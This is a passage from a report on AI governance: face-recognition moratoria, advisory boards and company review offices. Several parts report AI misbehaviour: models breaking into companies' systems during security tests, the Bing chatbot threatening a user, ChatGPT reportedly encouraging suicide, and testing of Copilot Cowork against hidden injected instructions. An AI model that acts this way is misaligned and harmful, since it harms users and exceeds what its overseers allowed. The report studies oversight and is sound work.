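| Microsoft, June 11 | No sales to US police departments until there is a national law "grounded in human rights" | Police abroad, and no mention of US federal agencies | Written into the terms of its cloud services, and extended in 2024 to its Azure OpenAI service |

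Floyd's murder was not an AI incident, but it made an existing complaint much harder to ignore. The Gender Shades audit and its repeat had already exposed bias in all three companies' software, and civil liberties groups had campaigned against police use of Amazon's product, Rekognition. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, announced his company's decision in a letter to Congress about police reform. Amazon did not mention Floyd in its short statement, but said it hoped a year would give Congress time to pass rules.

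Some restrictions predated the protests. Google held back its face-recognition tools in 2018, and Microsoft turned down a request from a Californian police force in 2019 because of human rights concerns. The three companies had been under pressure to take such steps for about two years, and the murder probably determined when they acted and how publicly.

In 2023, The Verge reported that IBM had a contract worth nearly $70 million to provide biometric matching to the British Home Office, for use by police and immigration officials. IBM replied that this was not general-purpose face recognition and that the system could not be used for mass surveillance, partly because it did not process video. IBM may be reading its 2020 promise accurately, but many people who welcomed that promise at the time would have been surprised by the contract.

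Amazon's promise was also narrower than it had sounded. In January 2024, a US government list of AI projects showed that the FBI had begun a project using Rekognition. Amazon denied that it had relaxed the moratorium, and said it applied to one feature, face comparison, when police departments use it in criminal investigations. Rekognition has many other features, and the listing did not show that the FBI was comparing faces.

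### Why some promises lasted longer

In 2024, nearly four years after making their face-recognition promises, Amazon and Microsoft still publicly stood by them. Google's weapons exclusion lasted longer than that before the company deleted it, so the age of the promises alone does not distinguish the two cases. The difference is that Amazon and Microsoft had given up very little by keeping theirs.

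Amazon's police business appeared to be tiny. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the best-known customer, was paying about $7 a month for its searches, The Washington Post reported in 2019. Microsoft said it was not selling face recognition to US police departments anyway. Google gave up Project Maven, also a small contract, within three months of the news coming out. The exclusion became expensive later, as military demand for AI grew.

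Narrow wording helped the promises survive, because Amazon and Microsoft kept almost all their customers. Microsoft could even sell other software to the same police departments. Google had excluded weapons for every customer in every country with no end date, so its promise was more likely to conflict with something the company wanted. However, the survival of a narrow promise can be less impressive. IBM's promise is still intact on IBM's reading, but it did not stop the company from supplying face matching to a government for police use.

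The promises also differed in the conditions for ending them. Microsoft tied its ban to a national law, which Congress hasn't passed. Until it does, the ban continues without anyone at Microsoft having to renew it, and an executive who wanted to end it early would have to explain why the condition no longer applied. Amazon's ban had a fixed term of one year, so the company had to decide again after the protests had faded, and it chose to extend the ban. Google made its promise subject only to its own willingness to learn, a condition a company can meet at any time.

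The buyers also differed in their power to punish a refusal. A sheriff's office can do little to punish Amazon for refusing a sale. When Anthropic refused the "all lawful purposes" terms in 2026, the Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months and labelled it a "supply chain risk", as Nolan described. Anthropic went to court over the label, and Google's lawyers must have known about the dispute.

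There are too few cases to tell which of these differences mattered most. Small revenue seems the most likely, since it also makes narrow wording and renewals easy for the companies to accept. If so, the face-recognition bans have not yet been seriously tested against the companies' commercial interests.

### Microsoft's draft code of 2026

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which THE Journal covered in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Unlike Google's Principles, which covered what the company would build and sell, the code is about how Microsoft's models should behave.

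The draft ranks human control first, above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules to complete it.

These rules are more specific than most of the principles Jobin and colleagues collected, and testers could check them by switching a model off or giving it a task it can't finish honestly. Unlike the older documents, they could also shape the product directly, because developers can train a model on a written code. But Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training. It plans to revise the text and use the revision to guide development from 2027. For now the code is a principles document like the others, and nobody can judge it by its effects.

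The events just before Microsoft's code may have affected its timing or wording, but there is no direct evidence that they did. That summer, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their models broke into real companies' systems during security tests, in some cases because they pursued a task recklessly. The code's rule that a model should fail rather than get around its limits fits those events fairly well. But the models weren't Microsoft's, and the company's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, had been promoting "humanist superintelligence" under human control since November 2025. The convictions of Microsoft's leaders explain the code at least as well as the incidents do.

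### A standard to appeal to

Defenders of principles documents accept much of this. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji and colleagues, several of them then at Google, acknowledges that critics find AI principles vague and short on accountability, but proposes using them as a "North Star" for internal auditors. Before a product's release, the auditors would ask how it might fail to meet each principle. They need something to measure the product against, and without a universal standard, they can use the company's own promises.

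The same argument applies to people with less access. Employees, reporters and politicians can quote a company's words back at it, which is harder to dismiss than a general complaint about ethics. The 2018 list gave three US senators a broken promise to ask about after Google's revision. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2025), they quoted all four deleted exclusions, asked why Google had removed them, and asked whether it was developing anything that could count as a weapon. They also quoted phrases from the new Principles and demanded a detailed account of how Google would live up to them.

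Amazon's case modestly supports this defence. The moratorium gave reporters a reason to ask about the FBI project, and Amazon had to state on the record what it still would not sell.

Individual pledges can also be compared with later conduct. In 2018, Hassabis and Google DeepMind, among others, pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In a summary of his essay, Turner argued that signatories should explain how the Pentagon deal fits the pledge, renounce the pledge, or quit. He also quoted Hassabis as claiming that "nothing's changed about our principles", and pointed out that Hassabis had co-written the post that removed the weapons exclusion. The comparison is damaging and anyone can check it, but Google kept the contract.

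The two protests at Google are the hardest evidence to reconcile with this defence. In 2018, before Google had any AI Principles, employees appealed to its "core values" and reputation, and won. The 2026 protest failed even though employees could quote years of written promises, including the ones Google had deleted.

Employees had less bargaining power than in 2018. The open letter gathered around a thousand signatures, about a third of the 2018 petition's total. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff, and that after Maven the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Google could also point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms. A Google DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know the company had signed the deal.

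## Outside advisory boards

The Google employees who protested in 2026 were criticising their own employer, which can be risky. Members of an outside advisory board have jobs elsewhere, often at universities or charities, so they can tell a company that a product is a bad idea without endangering their careers. But the company usually chooses them, decides what they see and can stop consulting them.

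### What makes a board matter

Five design choices largely determine what a board can do:

- Who appoints and pays the members. A company can pick everyone itself, or let a separate committee choose the first members and the board choose the rest. If it also sets the budget each year, members may worry that harsh advice will cost them their funding. Paying several years' money into a trust reduces that worry.
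- What members may see. Outsiders depend on the company for information, and it can delay a document or hide the important part in a long one. A board that can question employees or hire its own auditors is harder to mislead.
- Whether the board publishes its advice. A company can ignore private advice at no cost to its reputation.
- Whether the company must answer. A duty to reply publicly forces the company to give reasons, even if it rejects the advice. A few boards can bind the company, usually by contract, but a court may award compensation instead of making the company comply. Rights attached to shares are stronger. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, holds special shares that let it elect company directors.
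- Who can dissolve the board. A company can end an ordinary advisory group with a blog post. A separate legal body is harder to abolish, though it still needs money.

Some of these choices conflict. A company will show unreleased products more readily to people who can't talk about them, so advisers may have to give up some freedom to publish in return for seeing a plan early.

### Two boards that ended at Google

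On March 26, 2019, Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) presented the council as a complement to the internal reviews under Google's AI Principles. Members would discuss problems such as face recognition at four meetings that year, and Google planned to publish a summary. The announcement did not give members the power to inspect products or commit Google to responding to their advice.

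Two of the members Google had chosen were especially controversial: Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of employees called for James's removal over what they described as anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant views, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Within a week, Time reported, one member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had declined the invitation.

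Staff protest led Google to end the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it. Google promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions, but it is hard to check whether it did. The council was supposed to advise on the Principles, which staff protest had also helped to produce less than a year earlier.

DeepMind Health's panel of independent reviewers had a better design. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, was using about 1.6 million patients' records from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, for an app that warns doctors about acute kidney injury. In 2016 reporters revealed how much data its agreement with the trust covered. DeepMind Health appointed the reviewers that year, but the timing alone doesn't show whether the dispute over the data was the cause.

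The reviewers were unpaid, but they had a budget, could question staff, published annual reports and commissioned an outside security test. They had no veto, and the most important finding in the dispute came from Britain's data protection regulator, which ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken the law.

In 2018 the reviewers pressed DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its relationship with Alphabet, Google's parent company. That November, DeepMind announced that the team behind the app would move to Google. The panel ended as the relationship that had worried the reviewers became much closer.

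### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The company does not seem to have had a well-known AI failure before then. Axon appointed the first members and paid each $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for every meeting they attended. The board held two formal meetings a year. The Policing Project at New York University's law school did research for the board and drafted its reports.

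Axon's AI ethics board could only advise the company, but for a while this seemed to work. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members credited the board with helping to keep face recognition out of Axon's products and with persuading the company to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. The members had an obvious reason to think well of their own influence, but they cited specific products and features that a police supplier could have sold, and they admitted that Axon had sometimes rejected their advice.

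In spring 2022, Axon consulted its outside advisory board about a small pilot of a Taser-equipped drone. Police would use the drone only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot, set out the controls it would want if Axon went ahead anyway, and began work on a public report.

A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, proposed using Taser drones to stop school shootings (Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*). The plan went far beyond the pilot, with drones and live-streaming cameras placed in schools and other public places in advance. Board members had pleaded with the company to hold back, and said it had broken its commitment to consult them.

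Nine members resigned on June 6. Axon had already paused the project, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), which put the board at 13 members. Smith called it "unfortunate" that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. Barry Friedman, one of those who resigned, replied that Axon was at least a couple of years from having a product and had no need to rush, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

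### Is resignation a power?

The resignations seem to have influenced Axon more in a few days than the 8–4 vote did in several weeks. People outside Axon didn't need to understand the board's procedures to see that most of the company's ethics advisers had quit. The threat of public resignations gives influence even to a board with no formal authority.

But it is hard to say how much the resignations contributed to the pause. Putting armed drones in schools was likely to attract fierce criticism anyway, and Axon gave up little by promising only to pause a product that was years away.

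Axon's later actions make the victory look smaller. The company went on to buy a military drone maker, according to the headline of Reilly's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. The purchase doesn't prove that Axon revived the Taser drone, but the resignations clearly hadn't ended its interest in drones. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, the technology the old board had helped keep out. Axon had formed another advisory group, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, but most of the members who had fought over these questions for years were gone.

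Board members can therefore use resignation only once. It works best against a plan that is already public and unpopular, and members who resign lose any influence over later plans. The company can also respond by choosing advisers who are less likely to quit. The members may still have been right to leave, since staying would have lent their reputations to a company that had just bypassed them.

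### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's board rules on posts, mainly on Facebook and Instagram, and has no control over AI models. It is relevant because it has much stronger legal protection than the other boards discussed here. Mark Zuckerberg proposed it in 2018, after years of criticism over what Facebook removed and what it left up, and the board began taking cases in 2020. A long series of scandals plausibly led to its creation, though no single incident explains it.

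Meta funds its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back. The trust funds a separate company, which contracts with the board's members. Meta appoints the trustees, but a committee of the board now selects new members, who can serve up to three three-year terms. Members work part-time and reportedly earn six-figure salaries.

Meta must follow the board's decisions on whether particular posts stay up. It does not have to follow the board's recommendations on wider policy, although it has committed to answering them publicly. The board made more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025 and Meta implemented about 75 percent, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. That is a respectable record for advice, but a clearer sentence in the rules counts as much toward that percentage as an expensive change to the product.

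The limits of Meta's Oversight Board showed in January 2025, when the company announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. The board had no vote on the decision, which affected far more posts than it could ever review. It later criticised Meta for making the changes hastily.

Funding is now the larger problem. In 2024, Meta promised its Oversight Board at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). In May 2026, the board's co-chair, Carozza, announced that further money would secure its operations through 2028, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. The board did not disclose the amount, but MediaPost reported $13 million, which would be less than half the yearly minimum Meta promised in 2024.

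Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Meta told board members it might stop funding the board after 2028. According to the article, Meta had already cut funding significantly in 2026 and signalled more cuts in each of the next two years, and the board's staff expected layoffs. Meta was also referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board.

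A Meta spokesperson said "nothing has changed", according to Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. But a source told Engadget that Meta had so far handed over only half of the 2028 money while the two sides discussed the Oversight Board's future. The board may expand its work beyond Meta. Platformer's sources also described a complete break, in which the trust would create a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

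The trust protects Meta's Oversight Board from sudden closure and gives it time to negotiate and perhaps find other customers, but it can't make Meta fund the board for another decade. Google's council had much less protection, because the company could end it immediately.

### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on October 14, 2025. Six weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) had described a growing number of reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicide or murder, or failed to intervene properly. The parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself had just sued the company.

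OpenAI said in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that it had begun consulting many of the experts informally earlier that year, including on parental controls, so it may have wanted outside advice before the lawsuit. The reports of harm are still the most likely reason it turned these informal conversations into a public council, since the council's subjects closely match the complaints.

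The council's role is to advise and ask questions. OpenAI wrote that "We remain responsible for the decisions we make", and its announcement did not promise to publish the council's advice or respond to it. The clearest examples of influence are modest, and in all of them the advice fitted what OpenAI already wanted to do. Individual members helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and influenced the tone of messages to parents whose child might be in distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) also credits the council with informing a feature that can alert a friend or relative when an adult user may be at serious risk of self-harm.

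Within hours of the council's launch, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says the council unanimously opposed the plan at a briefing in January 2026. Members feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age checks. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it intended to go ahead.

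OpenAI then delayed the feature and in March confirmed that the plan was on hold indefinitely (*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026). In September, the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The council got the result it wanted, but other pressures pushed OpenAI the same way. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, describes objections from employees and from investors who saw "relatively small upside" in the product. Engineers struggled to stop the models from producing illegal scenarios, and the age-prediction system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. OpenAI was also dropping other side projects. Since the company had been willing to overrule a unanimous council in January, these other pressures probably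 mattered more than the council's objections. The council may have strengthened the case of people inside the company who already had doubts.

The council's membership has also changed. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* reported eight founding members, but by June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six, without Andrew Przybylski of Oxford and Sara Johansen of Stanford. In August, OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) quoted a Dr. Sara Johansen as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. If this is the same person, she now works for the company she advised, which could increase her influence over its products but means she is no longer independent.

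### How the boards do on the four tests

| Board | Still exists? | Authority | Staff and money | Used against commercial interest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | No, ended after nine days | Advice only | None known | No |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | No, ended after the 2018 move to Google | Could investigate and publish, with no veto | A budget until the end | Published criticism, but no known case of stopping a product |
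| Axon's board | No, though Axon formed another advisory group | Advice only | Fees for members and research support | Yes, on face recognition and a social media tool, but only through persuasion |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Yes | Binding on single posts, advisory on policy | Funded through 2028, but shrinking | Often overrules Meta, usually with little revenue at stake |
| OpenAI's council | Yes, with fewer listed members | Advice only | Not disclosed | Opposed adult mode, which OpenAI shelved for several reasons |

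Axon's board had almost no formal power, yet for several years it seems to have influenced what the company sold. Meta's board can make binding decisions, but each one matters little to Meta's business. A board with the legal protection of Meta's and the early view of new products that Axon's had would be a much better test of whether outsiders can restrain a company, but none of these five companies has set one up.

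## Review offices inside Microsoft and Google

Review office staff work for the company, so they can see a product while engineers are still designing it, which few outside advisers can do. But their jobs depend on executives whose plans they may have to oppose.

Microsoft's review office is the strongest case for the claim that scandals produce lasting safety institutions. In 2016 the company had to shut down its chatbot Tay within a day of its release. Ten years later, Microsoft has a written standard for AI products and an office that reviews hundreds of its riskiest projects a year. Google began its own reviews in 2018 to apply its AI Principles, and has reorganised the people responsible for them several times.

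### How a review works

A review starts when a planned product or sale meets a written trigger. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a project needs a "Sensitive Use" review if people could foreseeably use or misuse it in a way that would:

- seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, for example by deciding who gets health care first
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
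- restrict or undermine human rights, as cameras in public places might restrict the right to assemble.

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI also keeps a list of restricted uses, according to the company's entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. When Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, it prohibits any restricted use. It can allow sensitive uses, but reviewers may require more safeguards first.

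Reviewers and the product team work out what could go wrong, test for it and agree on changes, such as filters, a smaller launch or limits on what customers may do.

Microsoft's review process is most vulnerable at the start, because reviewers rely on product teams to describe their own work. For generative AI, employees answer "a small set of fact-based questions", and software then assigns the requirements. The company says it has added quality checks, but a team that underestimates its product's risks could still get an easier review than it should.

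Appeals usually go to more senior managers. In Google's original system, a responsible innovation team made the first assessment, senior experts from across the company advised on harder cases, and a council of executives decided the most difficult ones. Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, led by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, meets quarterly to oversee the programme. The 2026 report does not describe a formal appeal process for product teams or for reviewers whose advice executives reject.

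### Why some reviewers get ignored

The best evidence on how such bodies work comes from *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024). The paper reports interviews from 2023 with 17 people who worked with AI or data science, eight of them at organisations with an internal review board.

| Organisation | What the board reviewed | How it decided |
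|---|---|---|
| Government body | Projects, according to their risk | No power to decide |
| Technology company | Documentation | No power to decide |
| Health organisation | Everything | Majority vote |
| Health organisation | Documentation | Unanimous vote |
| Health organisation | Everything | Decision by the co-chairs |
| Health organisation | Whatever developers asked it to review | No power to decide |
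| Two finance companies | Everything, in proportion to risk | Consensus |

Five of the eight boards, all in health or finance, could stop a project. The board at the only technology company did not have this power. Interviewees saw enforcement as a particular problem where boards lacked it.

Ten of the 17 said that reviews work better when they are part of something the organisation already does, such as risk management at a bank. Six mentioned support from leaders, and three of them considered it the most important factor. The most common obstacle was money, which 13 people raised. A finance company might approve a low-risk model almost instantly and a complex one in up to a month, while a review at one health organisation could take more than a year.

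Reviewers also struggle to show their value because nobody sees the failures they prevent. One finance company measured success by the absence of public failures. Another interviewee said that responsible-AI staff were often among the first to lose their jobs because they scored badly on metrics designed for programmers.

These are the opinions of a small group, and Hadley and colleagues did not check whether the boards with more power prevented more harm. But their findings give some reason to expect more of Microsoft than of most technology companies, because it already had mandatory security reviews for its software and its president took a personal interest in AI ethics.

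### From Tay to a permanent office

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental Twitter chatbot that imitated a young American and learned from its conversations. Users quickly found they could make it repeat offensive statements, and it began praising Hitler and insulting feminists. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

Peter Lee, who led the research division, apologised two days later. He wrote that Microsoft had tested Tay with different groups of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked this one. The company had also run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China without such an incident. Microsoft's checks before release had therefore failed, and Tay could plausibly have led to a review office.

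In 2017 Microsoft set up Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research), a committee of researchers, engineers and lawyers that advised the company's leaders on AI ethics. Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher who helped found the committee, said in 2018 that "significant sales have been cut off" because of its work. Other customers had to accept limits, such as a ban on using the software for face recognition.

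Aether could only advise. In 2019 Microsoft created the Office of Responsible AI to write company-wide rules and run the reviews, and it produced the first version of its Responsible AI Standard. The Standard translates principles such as fairness into tasks for product teams, such as assessing a system's likely impact before building it. Microsoft published the 2022 version, which set 17 goals.

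Microsoft rewrote the Standard again in 2025–26, with help from more than 80 employees on over 30 teams. The Standard now has separate chapters for AI that Microsoft develops and for other companies' applications that Microsoft deploys. Some requirements apply to every product of a given type, and others only to particular cases, such as AI agents or emotionally sensitive conversations.

### Did Tay cause it?

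Microsoft's leaders have given Tay some of the credit. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said in September 2017 that Tay had greatly influenced the company's approach to AI. Microsoft set up Aether that year, so his explanation dates from about the same time. In his book *Tools and Weapons* (2019), Smith described Tay as a lesson in the need for stronger safeguards.

But Horvitz had already organised a meeting of AI researchers on the technology's long-term effects in 2009 and launched a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University in 2014. In September 2016, Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Amazon and IBM, most of which had had no incident like Tay, founded the Partnership on AI to develop good practice.

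The content of the rules is also evidence against a simple account in which Tay led to them. The three triggers for a sensitive-use review fit the 2018 arguments about face recognition and automated decisions much better than Tay. A chatbot that insults people on Twitter might not have met any of them, unless reviewers had expected it to cause significant psychological injury. Microsoft added a set of requirements for generative AI only in 2023. In Microsoft's 2026 report, the history of the Standard starts with the company's commitment to human rights and mentions no incident.

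Tay probably made Aether easier to start, and it gave the founders an example that every engineer at Microsoft knew. The Office of Responsible AI would probably exist in much the same form without Tay. Public criticism could still have played a role, since the face-recognition dispute involved bias that Buolamwini and Gebru had exposed in Microsoft's own product.

### What Microsoft's reviewers have stopped or changed

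In its 2024 report, Microsoft counted more than 900 sensitive-use cases since 2019, including about 300 in 2023. Reviews continued after competition intensified, and by June 2026 the total was over 1,900, with more than 450 in the previous twelve months. More than 30 percent of the recent cases involved AI agents or similarly autonomous systems, and nearly 30 percent involved systems built for a particular customer.

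Microsoft also reviews generative AI products and features before release. In 2024 these reviews included every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every release of its own Phi models, according to Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The company counted nearly 2,500 such reviews in the year to June 2026, or almost 50 a week, so many of them must have been brief. The 2026 report calls them "pre-release reviews" in one passage and cases that teams submitted to get expert guidance in another.

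The report's account of these reviews doesn't include the number of refusals, which would be far more informative than the number of cases. Without it, we have to rely on individual examples. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported Microsoft's claim that it had declined to build and deploy particular applications. In the best-known case, a Californian police force had asked for real-time face recognition in officers' body cameras and patrol cars.

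When Microsoft published the new Standard in 2022, it announced that it would withdraw features that guessed a person's emotional state, gender or age from their face. It also limited access to software that can imitate a person's voice. Microsoft was already selling the face-analysis features, so it gave up some revenue by withdrawing them, although they were a minor part of its cloud business.

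Recent examples are mostly changes to products. Copilot Cowork, an agent, needed a sensitive-use review because it acts on the user's behalf, for example by sending emails and arranging meetings. Microsoft tested whether outsiders could take control of it by hiding instructions in documents or web pages. Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. It also refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance. It reached early users in March 2026 and went on general sale in June.

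For Copilot Health, which answers personal medical questions, reviewers worried about unreliable sources and about users leaving out important details. Someone with calf pain, for example, might not mention a recent long flight. The team made the product ask follow-up questions, involved more than 250 clinicians in evaluations, and at first released it only to selected American adults.

These changes sound useful, but Microsoft chose the examples, and most of them made the product easier to sell. A business customer does not want an agent that sends emails without permission. The accounts also don't show what the product teams would have done without the reviewers.

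### Bing under pressure

The Bing chatbot was a much harder test. Microsoft launched it to a limited group of users on February 7, 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. Microsoft's leaders saw a rare chance to challenge Google in search.

The New York Times reported in April 2023 that ethicists and other staff at Microsoft had written several warnings in 2022 about the technology behind a planned chatbot. They thought it could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual basis of society. Some thought a search engine was an especially bad place for a system that makes things up.

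They were right about the errors. In Microsoft's own launch demonstration, the Bing chatbot misstated figures from a clothing company's financial report. But the behaviour that made headlines differed from the dangers they had reportedly described. In long conversations, the chatbot became hostile or strangely emotional. It threatened a student who had published its hidden instructions, and told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

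Microsoft responded on February 17 by limiting users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. The limits worked reasonably well, since the trouble mostly came from long chats. Microsoft raised them within days and kept relaxing them over the following months. The company had no review office when it shut Tay down in 2016. It had one in 2023 but kept Bing running, and Bing mattered far more to its business than Tay had.

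*Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) quotes an executive who told staff in late 2022 that Nadella and Scott were applying "very, very high" pressure to get new models to customers. Scott now co-leads the council that oversees Microsoft's responsible-AI programme. This may give reviewers access to senior leadership, but it also means that the staff who question launches are overseen partly by someone who presses for them.

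In March 2023, Microsoft closed its separate ethics and society team. It told Meyer that it had expanded the Office of Responsible AI and placed more people in product teams to take responsibility for its principles. Joanna Bryson, a professor of technology ethics, doubted that this arrangement would be stable without the central team. The office still exists more than three years later, so she was too pessimistic, at least about its survival.

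### The test in India

Scott told Roose that Bing's odd behaviour would have been "impossible to discover in the lab". The behaviour had probably already appeared outside the lab. In November 2022, when Microsoft was testing chat features in India, a user complained on the company's support forum that a Bing chatbot calling itself Sidney was rude and insulting.

In June 2024 The New York Times published a more serious allegation from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve powerful new models before release. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

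Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that small tests had included results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them later. OpenAI replied only in general terms, saying it was proud of its safety record.

Kokotajlo's account is second-hand, but Microsoft's own correction shows that the company was able to put the model in front of the public before asking the board, even though the board had authority on paper. Microsoft's first denial is also worrying, because it suggests that even in 2024 the company did not have a clear record of which model it had tested on whom.

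### Google's reviews

Jen Gennai, who had helped write Google's AI Principles, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to apply them. The team drew on specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice, according to her Google biography. By the end of that year, Google had completed more than 100 reviews.

Some reviews had commercial consequences. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted to use AI to help decide whom to lend to, because reviewers feared the system would reproduce racial and gender bias. Google had also blocked new features for analysing emotions. These refusals, like the decision to hold back face-recognition tools, came before ChatGPT made AI products central to the company's future.

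In March 2023, during Google's emergency response to ChatGPT, two reviewers tried to stop the launch of its chatbot, Bard, because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. The New York Times reported that Gennai removed their recommendation from the risk assessment and played down the dangers. Gennai said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added more risks, and that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead. After her edits, senior executives approved a limited launch.

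Even by Gennai's account, the reviewers could describe the risks but could not refuse. The technology company's board in Hadley's study had the same limit.

Google has repeatedly changed where its responsibility staff work:

- In February 2021 it put its responsible-AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, to stabilise them after a dispute over ethics research, as Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, reported.
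- In early 2024 it split up the Responsible Innovation team after Gennai gave up her role as its leader. WIRED reported that the team had carried out more than 500 reviews the year before. Google said the change would strengthen the work.
- In April 2024 it moved the responsible-AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google's *Building for our AI future* added that other responsibility staff had recently joined the central Trust and Safety team.
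- In August 2026 it decided to move about 90 responsibility staff out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy.

The April 2024 changes came two months after the scandal over Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis, which had led Google to stop the chatbot temporarily from generating pictures of people. Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* reported the two events together. Google said it made the changes partly because its products need to be accurate and trustworthy. However, it was merging AI research teams at the same time, so it might have moved the responsibility staff even without the scandal.

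The Wall Street Journal's Erin Woo first reported the 2026 move after seeing an internal email, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. Staff told managers that they would lose independence and know less about what the Gemini teams were building. Google turned down some requests to stay in DeepMind's research groups.

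DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September and described it as part of a wider reorganisation. In August, Demis Hassabis had given up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quoted Sundar Pichai's message to staff: "We have to accelerate all this work".

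A reasonable argument for putting testers outside the laboratory whose models they test is that the laboratory's managers no longer control their careers. The old Responsible Innovation team had also sat within global affairs, according to WIRED. But a policy division has an interest in favourable findings too, because it has to defend Google to governments. The staff's worry about access is also hard to dismiss, since Google gave the same concern as its reason for moving people closer to the models in 2024.

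### The four tests in late 2026

Microsoft's review office easily passes the test of existence. It is seven years old and has outlasted the ethics and society team and several generations of AI. Google's original review team is gone, but other groups still do much of its work, so its end is closer to succession than to termination.

The review offices' authority is harder to judge. Microsoft's reviewers can require safeguards, and its rules prohibit some uses outright, but the India test showed that a product team could proceed before getting a required approval. Google's reviewers seem to have less formal power, and since 2025 they have had no written ban on weapons to cite.

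Both companies still pay for this work. Microsoft reported in 2024 that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full-time, and the growing number of cases suggests that it has kept investing. Google has a substantial team of 90 people, but their budget matters less if they can't see new models early enough to test them properly.

Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest after an ethics review is a better recent example of a review office acting against commercial interest than any known at Microsoft. Microsoft's clearest refusals, over the Californian police request and the emotion-reading software, came before ChatGPT. Its reviewers may well have blocked other projects since then without publicity, but they are not known to have stopped any of Microsoft's major AI products.

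## Specialist ethics and safety teams

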